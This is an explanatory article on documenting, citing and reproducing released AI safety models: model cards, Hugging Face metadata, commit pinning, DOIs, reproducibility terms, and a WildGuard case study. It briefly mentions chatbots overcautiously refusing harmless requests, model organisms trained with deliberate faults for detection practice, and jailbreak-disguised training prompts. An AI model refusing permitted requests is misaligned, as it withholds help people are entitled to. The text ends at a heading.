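# Model cards, paper links and citation records for released AI safety models

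## What a safety model release consists of, and what it means to reproduce one

AI safety models are machine-learning models that researchers and companies publish for use in safety work. Some classify text as harmful or harmless. Some lack dangerous knowledge because their developers kept it out of the training data, and others contain a fault that their developers added for other people to practise finding. These models are usually easy to download, but checking the developers' claims, building on a model and crediting the right people are harder and depend on the model's description, research paper and citation record.

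### The parts of a release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. Developers of safety models usually start with an existing model, called the base model, and fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples), compress it, or merge it with another model. They may then publish a complete new set of weights, or only an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that changes the base model and cannot run without it. A user of an adapter therefore needs the right version of both.

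Weights can process text only with a tokenizer, which splits the text into numbered pieces called tokens and turns the model's output tokens back into words. A prompt template supplies the fixed wording around each input, which for a classifier often includes the definitions of harm the model should apply. Other people can use the training code and training data to rebuild the model, and the evaluation code and test data to check its scores.

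Developers keep most of these files in a repository, a versioned folder on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Each saved change is a commit, and the commit hash identifies that exact state of the repository, even after later changes. The model card, which on Hugging Face is the repository's README file, explains what the model is, how its developers made it, what it is for and where it fails. A machine-readable block at the top of the card, called the card metadata, lists the licence, datasets, base model and similar facts. Hugging Face can also link the card to a paper automatically.

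The paper describes the experiments. Authors often post it first as a preprint, a version made public before or without peer review, usually on the free server arXiv. The last part of the release is the citation record, which lists a work's authors, title, venue, year and identifier in a structured form. Authors usually provide it as an entry in BibTeX, a text format that reference software can read. The identifier may be a DOI, a permanent, registered identifier for a published work or dataset.

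Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, in the copy of 7 September 2026, has a slot for nearly all of these parts, but marks the base model, the paper and the citation as optional. It has separate entries for who developed the model, who shared it online and who wrote the card. These can be three different groups, and none of them has to match the paper's author list.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record, the model card. They argued that people choosing a model had almost no way to learn where it performed badly, and that researchers had found errors in commercial face-recognition systems only after companies had deployed them. They proposed nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation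 data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Model details would include the version, the paper and the preferred citation, and metrics would include decision thresholds, the scores at which a classifier switches from one label to the other. One of their two sample cards described a detector of toxic comments, so a safety classifier was among the first models to have a card. Later developers have filled in the sections unevenly. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for writing cards automatically, cites an analysis in which evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete.

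### Three kinds of safety release

A safeguard model classifies prompts or responses as harmful or not, or classifies responses as refusals. Companies use these models to filter what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, and researchers use them as judges to score another model's answers. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, counts content filters among the components of an AI system, and on that view a filter's mistakes are the system's mistakes. A user needs to know the harm categories, the exact input format, the languages and kinds of text on which the developers tested the model, how often it misses harm or raises false alarms, and what its outputs mean. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), a guide by researchers who fine-tuned over 1,200 models, recommends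 publishing the final model with a complete card and with labels that match its output. Without such labels, users of a classifier that returns 0 or 1 have to guess which number means "harmful".

Developers of a filtered model remove documents on a dangerous subject, such as the production of biological weapons, before training so that the model never learns the material. Its users are mostly researchers who want to know how robust the filtering is, for instance whether the model still does poorly on the subject after further training on it, or when a prompt contains the missing facts. They need to know how the filter chose documents, what share of the data it removed, and which stages of training the developers applied it to. They also need a comparison model that differs only in having been trained on the unfiltered data. Without one, they can't tell from the published weights whether a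 low score on a test of dangerous biology comes from the filter or from the model being small and weak.

A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that others can test methods of finding or fixing it. Users need to know what the fault is, how the developers trained it in, how often and under what conditions it appears, and which base model to compare against. The card should also warn against deploying the model. An investigator who reads a complete card before trying to find the fault will already know what the fault is, so developers can describe it in a separate file, as long as the card gives its location.

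### Running, reproducing and replicating

Suppose a paper introduces a safeguard model and reports its accuracy on a set of test prompts. Downloading the weights and running the model on a sentence shows only that the files work. Reproduction means getting the reported result again from the released weights, code and data, which here is the same accuracy on the same prompts. Replication means getting the same finding with a newly trained model or new data, for example by training another classifier with the same method or by showing that the original model does as well on new prompts.

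These definitions stay close to those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which ties reproducibility to the original data and code, and replicability to studies that each gather their own data. Retraining a model from its released data and code is a borderline case. It would count as reproduction under the report's wording because the inputs are the same. But random starting weights and other chance elements of training produce a different model each time. A good result from the new model supports the training method but doesn't confirm the scores of the released checkpoint, so replication is the more useful word.

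Other fields have given the two words the opposite meanings. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford, who in the early 1990s wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild a paper's figures with a single command. In 2006, the biostatistician Roger Peng and his co-authors added "replication" for independent studies with new data, and *Reproducible Research* (2020) finds the same usage in epidemiology, medicine and statistics. A 2009 machine-learning workshop paper swapped the words, offering little justification beyond its author's view that the choice was reasonable. Others followed, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society of computer scientists, in the badges it introduced in 2016 for papers whose results outsiders had confirmed.

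The ACM swapped its definitions in 2020. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep their old meaning. A "Results Reproduced" badge from 2019 therefore means that another team built its own materials from scratch, while the same badge from 2021 means that the team used the authors' materials. The only safe habit is to define the words wherever one uses them, as Barba recommends.

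Standards differ on how closely a reproduction must match the original results. Under the strict standard in *Reproducible Research*, the same data and code should give the same numbers apart from differences in machine precision. The website secartifacts, which carries the rules security conferences use to check the materials behind a paper, has a looser standard. Reviewers award a "Results Reproduced" badge if they obtain the main results within an allowed tolerance, and there are separate badges for materials that are publicly available and for materials that work. The strict standard seems right for scoring fixed test prompts with fixed weights and no random sampling. This should give almost identical labels every time, so a gap of several points would mean that something in the setup differs. Long training runs need the tolerance. For experiments that would take too long to repeat in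 full, the secartifacts rules call for instructions and expected results for a shortened version alongside the long one.

### "We scored the outputs with safeguard model X"

Imagine that this sentence is all that a paper's authors write about their judge. A reader can find model X and run it, and still has to guess at the following:

- Which commit the authors used. Developers can replace the weights, the tokenizer or the settings in a repository without changing its name.
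- Which prompt template. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one general-purpose model twelve differently worded instructions for judging the same answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of the chatbot DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ran from 13.3% to 37.5%. For GPT-4.1 it moved by only 2.1 points. The experiment cannot show which wording is the most accurate, and a dedicated safeguard model might be steadier, but the wording is clearly part of the measurement. The card sections of 2019 have no place for it, a gap that Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026), in *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, want to fill with separate "prompt cards".
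- Which number format. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and users short of memory round them to eight or four bits, a step called quantization, which changes the outputs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting both the number of bits and the method of rounding.
- Which decoding settings. Many safeguard models write their verdict as text, one token after another. The software may always take the likeliest next token or may draw at random among likely ones, and with random draws the same answer can be "safe" on one run and "unsafe" on the next.
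- Which rule turned the output into a label. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025), one judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and another, Meta's safeguard model Llama Guard, from 0 to 1, so a reader needs to know where the authors drew the line. Llama Guard also produced some text that the researchers could code neither as safe nor as unsafe, and they entered "NA". In Zhang's experiment 4.6% of the verdicts were unreadable. Counting them all as harmful instead of all as safe would have moved the overall rate by 4.6 points.

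Gaps like these prevent comparison between papers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the researchers would not directly compare their attack on a chat model with the best result in an earlier study because they had not used the identical judge, although they expected the two judges to mostly agree. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found that changes to the target model's template or number format also shift results, and they urge researchers to publish the exact judge setup.

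The commit is the easiest item on the list to specify. The functions described in Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* fetch the newest version of a repository unless the user sets the `revision` option to a branch, a version tag or a commit hash. Setting it to a commit hash is called pinning. If researchers pin a model with, for example, `revision="877b84a8f93f2d619faa2a6e514a32beef88ab0a"` and print the full hash in their paper, readers can fetch the same files. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) pins all eight of its models this way and notes that the hash fixes the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer together.

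A model's name, main branch or version tag can point to different files at different times. Bandit's *B615*, a test in a security scanner for Python code, flags downloads that specify only one of these, since an attacker could change the files behind it. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2446* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how this can also happen by accident. Two unpinned downloads in one run can fetch different commits without warning if somebody updates the repository in between. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of published research, classes a missing or ambiguous version as a "versioning smell", a sign that the work may be hard to reproduce.

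Even careful papers can leave small gaps in their model records. The appendix to *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a study of web-traffic software, lists the repository, number format, download date and commit of 15 models. But it gives only the first seven characters of each commit hash, and Hugging Face's download function accepts only full hashes, so a reader has to look up the rest. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tested ways of detecting risky requests from a model's internal activity, also printed shortened hashes but supplied the complete ones with its reproduction materials. However, the study could not verify that its four-bit copy of a model came from the same commit as the 16-bit version, so it could not attribute the differences between the two to number format alone.

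Pinning a model to a hash fixes only what is in the repository, and the authors may have written their own template, decoding settings and labelling rule in code stored elsewhere. An adapter needs two hashes, one for the adapter and one for its base model. The loading software also has to apply the pin to every file. *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code*, a copy of an advisory on the site of the security company Corgea, describes how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, applied the user's pin to some files but not others. Open weights make a fixed version possible, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), but the owner can still withdraw the model, and then the hash is useless unless somebody kept a copy.

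### The three jobs of a citation

A citation credits the people who did the work, identifies the exact object the writer used, and shows what review the claim has had. One reference does all three for a traditional journal article, but it rarely can for a released model. The citation developers ask for is, in the words of Hugging Face's template, "often a paper", and citing a paper credits its authors without identifying a particular checkpoint. A repository name with a commit hash identifies the checkpoint but doesn't show what review the claim has had. It may also leave out most of the people who deserve credit, since a repository can belong to an organisation or to whoever uploaded the files.

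The review status shown in a citation record depends on which version of the paper it describes, and in BibTeX a few fields determine the version. According to a footnote on the preprint of Zhang's study, it is the manuscript from before peer review, a conference has accepted the paper, and the published version may differ in content. Citing the preprint correctly identifies the source of the numbers a writer read, but doesn't show that the paper was accepted. A writer who cites the conference version to show this should check that the numbers are still the same.

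Conference reviewers judge experiments as the paper describes them, so acceptance is no evidence that a given commit yields the published scores unless someone ran the released files. Badges can supply that evidence separately. ACM SIGIR, the ACM's group for research on search engines, treats its badges as both recognition for authors who release code or data and an endorsement that the results hold up. To let other researchers cite datasets and software directly, each one gets its own DOI, linked to the paper.

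## Hugging Face, and how a model card is tied to a paper

On Hugging Face, developers can record a model's paper, base model and training data in machine-readable form, so other people can follow those records from one repository to the next. The records come from the metadata block at the top of the model card and the links in the text below it.

### The metadata block

Developers write the block in YAML, a plain-text format made of field names and values, between two lines of three hyphens. They can type it by hand, fill in a form on the website that covers some of the fields, or generate it with a Python library, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* in the copy of August 2026. The site's software turns most of the values into tags under the model's name and into filters for model search. The block for an invented safeguard model might look like this:

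```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
language:
- en
pipeline_tag: text-classification
base_model: example-lab/small-chat-1b
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- example-lab/harmful-prompts
new_version: example-lab/prompt-filter-v2
---
```

| Field | What it produces |
|---|---|
| `license` | The licence on the model page, and a search filter |
| `language` | A tag for English |
| `pipeline_tag` | A tag for the task, a search filter, and the choice of widget for trying the model on the page |
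| `base_model` | A display of the base model, and a place for this model in searches for the base model's descendants |
| `base_model_relation` | The kind of descent, here a fine-tune |
| `datasets` | The words "Datasets used to train:" and a link, if the dataset is on the site |
| `new_version` | A link to the newer model |

A developer whose licence isn't on the standard list enters `other`, with the licence's name and a link to its text. Hugging Face infers some fields if developers leave them out. For many models, it takes the task from the configuration file. It used to assume that a model with such a file and no other clue worked with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, but developers have to state this for repositories created after August 2024.

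The `new_version` field helps someone who wants the best current filter but can mislead someone checking a paper. If version 1 points to version 2 and version 2 points to version 3, the page for version 1 links directly to version 3, which the paper's authors may never have tested.

### Recording descent from a base model

The `base_model` field names one repository, or several if the developers merged models. The model's relation to its base can be `adapter`, `merge`, `quantized` or `finetune`. Hugging Face infers this relation unless the developers set it.

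This is probably the most useful field in the block for safety work. It identifies the other model needed to use an adapter or a model organism. Users can also start from a base model and list everything that other people have declared as built on it. Since 28 May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, the model search has also had a "Base only" switch that hides all fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies, and a filter that lists only one of these kinds.

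These searches depend on what developers enter, so a fine-tuned model whose developer left the field blank would presumably look like an original. The documented examples of the field also contain only repository names, without a commit hash, so they don't show which version of the base model a descendant came from. Developers who want to record the exact parent have to put its hash in the text of the card.

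If a developer trains one model from scratch on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, neither is the parent of the other, so none of the four relations describes the pair. The card's text therefore has to name the comparison model.

### Evaluation results, old format and new

In the older format, developers put scores in the metadata block under a field called `model-index`. Hugging Face gives the example of Yi-34B, a general-purpose language model. The entry lists the task (text generation), the test (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, with 25 worked examples in the prompt), the score (64.59) and its source, a public leaderboard. The model's page shows the result in a small panel.

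Hugging Face introduced a replacement on 5 February 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Scores now go into small separate files in an `.eval_results/` folder, and the site shows them on the model page and on the test dataset's leaderboard. The March 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes the feature as still in progress. Each file must give the dataset, the task and the score. Developers may add the dataset's commit hash, the date, a link to the evaluation logs or a paper, and notes on the setup.

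The new format helps people check safety models in two ways. First, a result gets a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect, an evaluation program, and the file includes a valid token proving this. Second, anyone can propose a score file for any model through a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept ("merge") or close. While the request is open, the score appears on the model's page with the label "community". A researcher who fails to reproduce a classifier's accuracy can therefore put the lower number next to the developer's, at least until the owner closes the request.

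The format requires the dataset to be a registered benchmark. In March 2026, registration still required Hugging Face to add the dataset to an approved list, so a developer who tested a filter on private prompts can't use the format. The listed fields include a hash for the dataset but none for the model. A safeguard model's prompt template, decoding settings and labelling rule would have to go into the free-text notes. The documentation's two examples also give scores in different units, apparently a percentage (20.90) and a fraction (0.412).

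### From the card to the paper and back

The link to a paper does not come from the metadata block. When a user called Saied asked on Hugging Face's forum how to add a paper to a model's metadata, the answer was to put an arXiv link in the README file. The rest is automatic:

1. A developer puts a link to the paper's arXiv page, its arXiv PDF or its Hugging Face paper page in the card.
2. The site's software extracts the arXiv number and adds a tag to the repository, consisting of `arxiv:` and the number.
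3. If the site has no page for that paper yet, the software creates one.
4. A user who clicks the tag can open the paper page, or list all the other models whose cards link to the same paper.

The paper page has the authors' names, the abstract, a place for discussion, and the models, datasets and demonstrations whose cards link to the paper. *A Guide to Hugging Face's Papers Page*, from November 2025, explains that the arXiv page can also lead to the same models and datasets. So a single link in a model's card lets readers who start with the paper find the weights.

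The software only does this for arXiv. In the December 2024 copy of Hugging Face's *Paper Pages*, the staff said they did not support the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, because arXiv accounted for 95% of the paper links in users' repositories. They said they might add other hosts later, but they do not seem to have done so. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *huggingface-papers*, a set of instructions for software agents that use the site, still described paper pages as built on arXiv and included an indexing command that accepts only arXiv numbers. The August 2026 documentation mentions no other source for the tag.

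If a model card links only to conference proceedings or a DOI, readers can click the link, but the repository has no paper tag and doesn't appear among the models for that paper. A paper that was never posted as a preprint can't have a page on the site. Developers therefore have a practical reason to cite the preprint even after a conference has published the paper, as the developers of the safeguard model WildGuard do. Including both links adds only one line to the card.

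### What the link does not establish

A paper tag on a Hugging Face model means that the model's card links to that paper. The software adds the same tag when developers link to the paper that introduced their model, when someone else fine-tunes that model and keeps the link, and when a card links to a paper only as the source of test data. A reader who finds four models on a paper's page can't tell from the list which of them the authors tested.

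Even if the user picks the right repository, the published scores may belong to an earlier state of it, because the tag applies to the whole repository and contains no commit hash. The tag may not identify the version of the paper either. arXiv marks versions of a preprint with a suffix such as v1 or v2, but Hugging Face's indexing command accepts only the number without the suffix. If authors correct a table of results in version 2, the paper page stays the same, and so does the tag on any card that already linked to the paper.

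The link is also no evidence of who uploaded the weights. Anyone with an account can copy a model and its card into a new repository, and the copied link produces the tag there too. A paper that names the repository, and ideally the commit, is much better evidence, because its authors have then vouched for those files. Otherwise, a user can at least check whether the account that owns the repository belongs to one of the paper's authors, who can claim their papers on the site.

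### Claiming a paper

Hugging Face first tries to match papers to users by email address. If this fails, an author can open the paper page, click their name in the author list, choose "claim authorship" and confirm the request in their settings. A staff member then checks the request, and the paper page shows the claim as verified. Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors*, written for attendees of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the same steps.

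The May 2026 copy of the forum thread *Fail to claim authorship of the paper* records problems with claiming papers on Hugging Face. Staff review the claims by hand, and some users had been waiting for a while. One had received an email suggesting that he update his profile and try again, but two months later he still could not resubmit. Another did not get automatic approval despite registering the same email address with arXiv and Hugging Face. The thread attracts people whose claims failed, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, these cases are reason enough not to treat a missing claim as a sign that an uploader is an impostor.

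A verified claim connects a person to a paper, and other connections have to be set separately. In August 2026 the company actAVA AI found that somebody else had submitted its paper on a model called Cura 1T to Daily Papers, Hugging Face's feed of new research, without naming the company. A respondent in *Can you help adding our Cura 1T HF paper to organization* said that several authors already had accounts linked to the paper, but it did not appear on the company's page because nobody had linked it to the company. Adding the paper's address to a model card would not have done so either. Hugging Face's rules let an author, an administrator or the person who submitted the paper to Daily Papers, who may have had nothing to do with the research, change its project page, code repository and organisation.

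### Staff who add the missing links

Many developers upload a model without linking its paper, and Hugging Face's staff go through repositories and propose the link. Most of the requests described here come from Niels, a member of the community team who posts as nielsr.

Some time between February and April 2025 nielsr, in *Add link to paper, add pipeline tag*, proposed adding a paper link and the text classification label to a safety classifier's card, so that people could find the model from the paper's page and among the site's text classifiers. The developer merged it. In March 2025 the owners of a Microsoft model accepted nielsr's request to add a missing paper link, *Add metadata and links to model card*. Around the start of September 2026 nielsr, in *Add pipeline tag and paper link*, made the same two additions to another card and kept its existing citation and code link. That card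 had lacked a link to the site's paper page.

Staff sometimes add more than a paper link. In June 2026, nielsr also copied example code from the developers' repository into the model card, in *Link model card to Hugging Face paper page and add sample usage*. In July 2026, nielsr's request *Link model to paper and add metadata* supplied a whole citation section.

This help takes developers little effort, is useful to everyone who searches, and can also teach the developers. In a March 2025 copy of the thread for nielsr's *Add pipeline tag, link to paper*, one developer thanked Niels and planned to consult the request when uploading other models. In 2024, Nvidia's team responded to AdinaY's suggestion in *Add paper link to link the model to its paper* by editing the card themselves and closing the request.

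Developers may learn to leave the job to the staff. A few merged requests can't show whether that is happening, since nobody knows what those developers would have done without them. The arrangement also depends on staff noticing the model and the owner responding. Two of nielsr's requests, *Add pipeline tag and link to paper* and *Add pipeline tag and paper/project links*, were ready to merge but still open in copies from July and August 2026, respectively. A third, *Improve model card metadata and formatting*, would have removed an arXiv number from the metadata block, since it usually belongs in the card's text. In June 2026 the owner could not merge it because it conflicted with other changes to the same file.

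The more serious limit is that only the developers know which commit they evaluated, which threshold they used, and whether they want people to cite the preprint or the proceedings. A staff member can only find the paper and copy its citation. The requests seem clearly worth having because they help people find models and papers, but they do almost nothing to help anyone reproduce the results. A missing commit hash may even be harder to notice on a card that staff have tidied, because the card looks finished. Counts of how many cards link to a paper come from separate surveys of model cards.

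### DOIs for repositories

Developers can also make a model citable with a DOI, which doesn't require a paper. Hugging Face began issuing DOIs for models and datasets on 7 October 2022, as it announced in *Introducing DOI* (2022). It did so through DataCite, an organisation that registers DOIs for research data and similar objects.

To create a DOI, the owner opens the repository's settings, clicks "Generate DOI", accepts some restrictions and agrees that Hugging Face will pass their full name to DataCite. The owner can also edit the list of authors at this step, according to the August 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*. In *Change authors of citation with DOI*, a researcher complained that the automatic citation for a project's dataset credited only the person who had clicked the button, and a later reply announced the new field for editing authors. Once the DOI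 exists, the model page shows it as a tag, with a ready-made citation.

Once a repository has a DOI, its owner cannot delete or rename the repository, or change whether it is public, without asking Hugging Face's support staff. The owner can still change the files and may then generate a new DOI for the current state, which makes the earlier DOI outdated. Hugging Face presents this as an easy way to refer to a specific version.

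In practice, a Hugging Face DOI may not lead to the version it was generated for. In the forum post *DOI Metadata and Findability*, read in a copy from November 2025, a member of the Imageomics Institute, a research group, reported that the group had generated two DOIs for one dataset of beetles at two different commits, and that both led to the dataset's current state. As far as the writer could tell, only people with access to the repository's settings could see which commit belonged to which DOI, so the dataset's creators had to add links to the earlier states by hand. The writer preferred the system used by Zenodo, a research archive, where one DOI always leads to the newest version and each version also has its own DOI. Hugging Face's August 2026 documentation does not explain where an outdated DOI leads. If the behaviour is unchanged, a safety model's DOI identifies the repository but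 not the exact weights, and writers still need to give the commit hash. Replacing `main` with that hash in the address of the repository's file page gives a link to the exact state.

The DOI's permanence also depends on Hugging Face more than on the DOI system. DataCite lets the registering party change the address a DOI points to, and all of its descriptive data, at any time. Only the identifier is fixed. Hugging Face's staff can also remove a DOI, which lifts the block on deletion. In *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, fdelucaf described an organisation that had combined several public datasets into a new one and given it a DOI. The owner of one source then withdrew the licence that allowed this. The organisation could neither delete nor hide its dataset until it emailed Hugging Face and staff removed the DOI. In *Delete a repository with DOI*, nioni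 had generated a DOI by accident and got no reply to two emails. A volunteer's advice to use the company's chat server eventually solved the problem.

Developers of a safety model might discover after publication that a filtered model retains more dangerous knowledge than they had measured, or that a training set contains private messages, and want the files offline that day. If the files have a DOI, the developers would have to wait for a Hugging Face staff member to remove them. The restriction is also valuable, because it stops developers from quietly removing a model that other people's results depend on. A model's owner should probably decide how to handle withdrawal before creating a DOI. ABC Center's *DOI Generation* warns members of the Imageomics Institute not to create a DOI for any of the institute's repositories until its senior data scientist or its leadership has approved.

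## WildGuard, a NeurIPS paper whose model card cites the preprint

WildGuard is a safeguard model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released in June 2024 with researchers from the University of Washington and Seoul National University. It has 7 billion weights and works in English. Given a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, it predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Ai2 published the weights, data, code and a paper, which is more than most developers of safeguard models had done by then. The model is still popular, with 124,254 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 3 June 2026. The results on its model card differ from those in the paper, and the card's citation record leaves out NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper.

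### What the developers built and measured

Most earlier safeguard models judged only harm. In *WildGuard*, Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) use the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, to explain why that is not enough. One chatbot might explain how, while another might decline because it takes the question to be about violence. Both responses are harmless, so a classifier that detects only harm can't tell a useful chatbot from an overcautious one.

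The training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items: 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with a response. About 87% of the items are synthetic. The researchers had language models write harmful and harmless requests, and made many of them adversarial by disguising them with jailbreak tactics, which are tricks for getting around a chatbot's safety training. GPT-4 checked the responses, which other models had generated. In a sample of 500 items, its labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of items for prompt harmfulness, 82% for response harmfulness and 95% for refusal.

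Three people judged each prompt and response in the test set, WildGuardTest, and the majority decided. They often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses. The abstract's "5K labeled items" are labels, about 1,760 for each of the three questions, so there are only about a third as many different prompts. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. The researchers say they started with 1,725 pairs and removed some, but their appendix lists between 1,756 and 1,777 labels for each question.

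The paper gives most results as F1 scores. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high. These are the 2024 scores on WildGuardTest, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task | WildGuard | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | Best other open model |
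|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| Harmful responses | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Refusals | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 |

WildGuardTest comes from the same generating process as the training data, which may favour WildGuard. But WildGuard also did well on public tests from other groups, averaging 86.1 on harmful prompts against GPT-4's 84.6. Its lead on refusals is less impressive than it looks, because most of the rival models had no output for refusals, so the researchers counted a "harmful" verdict as compliance and a "safe" verdict as a refusal. Under that rule, a correct, harmless answer to the Python question counts as a refusal. When they scored harmful prompts only, the best rival reached 89.8 and WildGuard 94.0.

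The paper also tests WildGuard as a filter on a chatbot called Tulu 2. With the filter, the success rate of 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from zero to one (0.4%).

### The card, item by item

The metadata block of Ai2's *allenai/wildguard*, in the copy of 3 June 2026, gives the licence, the language, the dataset, some search tags and the questions on an access form, but it has no `base_model` field. Ai2 names the base model in the text of the card as Mistral-7B-v0.3, a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral, but the site's model tree doesn't pick this up. The tree shows an adapter that somebody built on WildGuard, but no parent model. A search for models derived from Mistral-7B-v0.3 will therefore probably miss WildGuard, although the page has a `mistral` tag, which covers the whole model family.

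The card contains no commit hash for WildGuard or for its base model. Its example code doesn't pin one either.

The prompt template is the most useful part of the card. Ai2 prints it in full, with a worked example and the three lines of output a user should expect. The template covers a prompt with a response, but many users want to check a prompt before any chatbot has answered it. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained the model on such cases with an empty response and the label "N/A" for the two questions about the response. The card doesn't mention this. The Python package from Han and colleagues handles these cases automatically and also reports when it can't read the model's output. People who work from the card have to make their own rules for both situations, and those rules could easily differ between papers.

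Hugging Face's page can also mislead users. Above the card, the site shows generic instructions for running a text model. For WildGuard, they send the words "Once upon a time," with a temperature of 0.5, a setting that makes the model pick at random among likely next tokens. A user who changes only the text would be running a classifier without its template and with random output. Mozilla.ai's documentation for a tool that runs the model, *wild guard*, warns that WildGuard has its own instruction wrapper and no chat template, the formatting that software can apply to an input automatically.

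The harm categories fall into four groups (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses) with 13 subcategories, from copyright violations to cyberattacks. WildGuard doesn't output the category, which the researchers left for future work, so a user who doesn't regard copyright violations as a safety problem can't filter out those verdicts.

Ai2 intends WildGuard for moderating content and measuring how often chatbots refuse. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, but the access form requires users to agree to use the model "for research purposes". The abstract on the conference's website promises a different licence, CC BY 4.0, for the data, models and code. A company that wants to filter its chatbot with WildGuard could do so under the Apache licence, and moderation is an intended use, but the access form seems to rule it out.

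The card has no error rates. Under limitations, Ai2 warns that WildGuard "will sometimes make incorrect judgments" and may let harmful content through, which is true of every classifier. The only numbers on the card are the largest gains over other models. It omits WildGuard's scores of 68.4 on responses to adversarial prompts and 70.8 on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot. The researchers list more specific limitations that are also missing from the card. Much of the data is synthetic, the responses come from a limited set of models, and other people may define harm or refusal differently. The paper doesn't give separate rates of missed harm and false alarms for these tests either, so anyone who needs them has to run the model on the test data.

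Ai2 refers readers to "the appendix of the paper" for the training settings. An early copy of the preprint lists them in Appendix D: two passes over the training data, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.000002 and about five hours on four graphics processors. In the conference version, the researchers point to Appendix B.

### Two sets of figures

According to the card, WildGuard beats other open models by up to 25.3% on refusal detection and GPT-4 by up to 4.8% on adversarial prompts. In the paper's abstract the gains are 26.4% and 3.9%.

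*WildGuard* appears to have had its current figures from the first preprint, so the card probably doesn't preserve numbers that were corrected later. The first version appeared on arXiv on 26 June 2024, followed by a second on 9 July and a third on 9 December, which is marked as the camera-ready version, the final text for the conference. A copy that appears to be the first version, since it still cites the team's own companion paper as "Anonymous", already has 26.4% and 3.9%. Two days after the first version appeared, Dziri (2024), one of the paper's authors, announced the release in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* with the other pair.

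| Text | Date | Gain on refusals | Gain over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, apparently version 1 | 26 June 2024 | 26.4% | 3.9% |
| Dziri's announcement | 28 June 2024 | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Conference proceedings | 2024 | 26.4% | 3.9% |
| Model card | copies of October 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Abstract on the conference's website | copy of September 2026 | 25.3% | 4.8% |

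The last row suggests an explanation. The *WildGuard* abstract on the website of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, ends by saying that the authors "will make" their data and models public. That text probably predates the release, perhaps because it was written for the reviewers, and whoever prepared the card and the announcement may have used it.

The model card and the paper give different figures for WildGuard's lead over GPT-4, but both describe the same result. On the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest, WildGuard scored 85.5 and GPT-4 scored 81.6. The card gives the relative gain, 4.8%, and the paper gives the 3.9-point difference as "3.9%".

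The 26.4% gain in the paper's abstract is relative. WildGuard scored 88.6 on refusal detection, which is 18.5 points, or 26.4%, higher than the 70.1 scored by a classifier called LibrAI-LongFormer-ref. The abstract gives the next gain in points without noting the change. LibrAI-LongFormer-ref was the only open model built to detect refusals, but it wasn't the strongest rival. WildGuard's relative gain over the strongest, a classifier from the HarmBench project, was 21.2%.

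The origin of the 25.3% is unclear. None of the open models' overall refusal scores in the published tables gives that figure when compared with WildGuard's. A score of 70.7 for LibrAI-LongFormer-ref would, so the researchers may have rescored that model between drafts.

The error is small and doesn't change anyone's view of WildGuard. But a reader who finds two different numbers can't tell from the card whether the cause is a typo, a different unit, an older draft or different weights. Only different weights would matter much, and readers can't rule them out without a commit hash. The card could prevent this confusion by giving the paper version and the scores, for example "F1 on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts: 85.5, against 81.6 for gpt-4-0125-preview (arXiv version 3, weights at commit ...)." Readers could then calculate the gain in points or percent.

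### Reading the card's citation record

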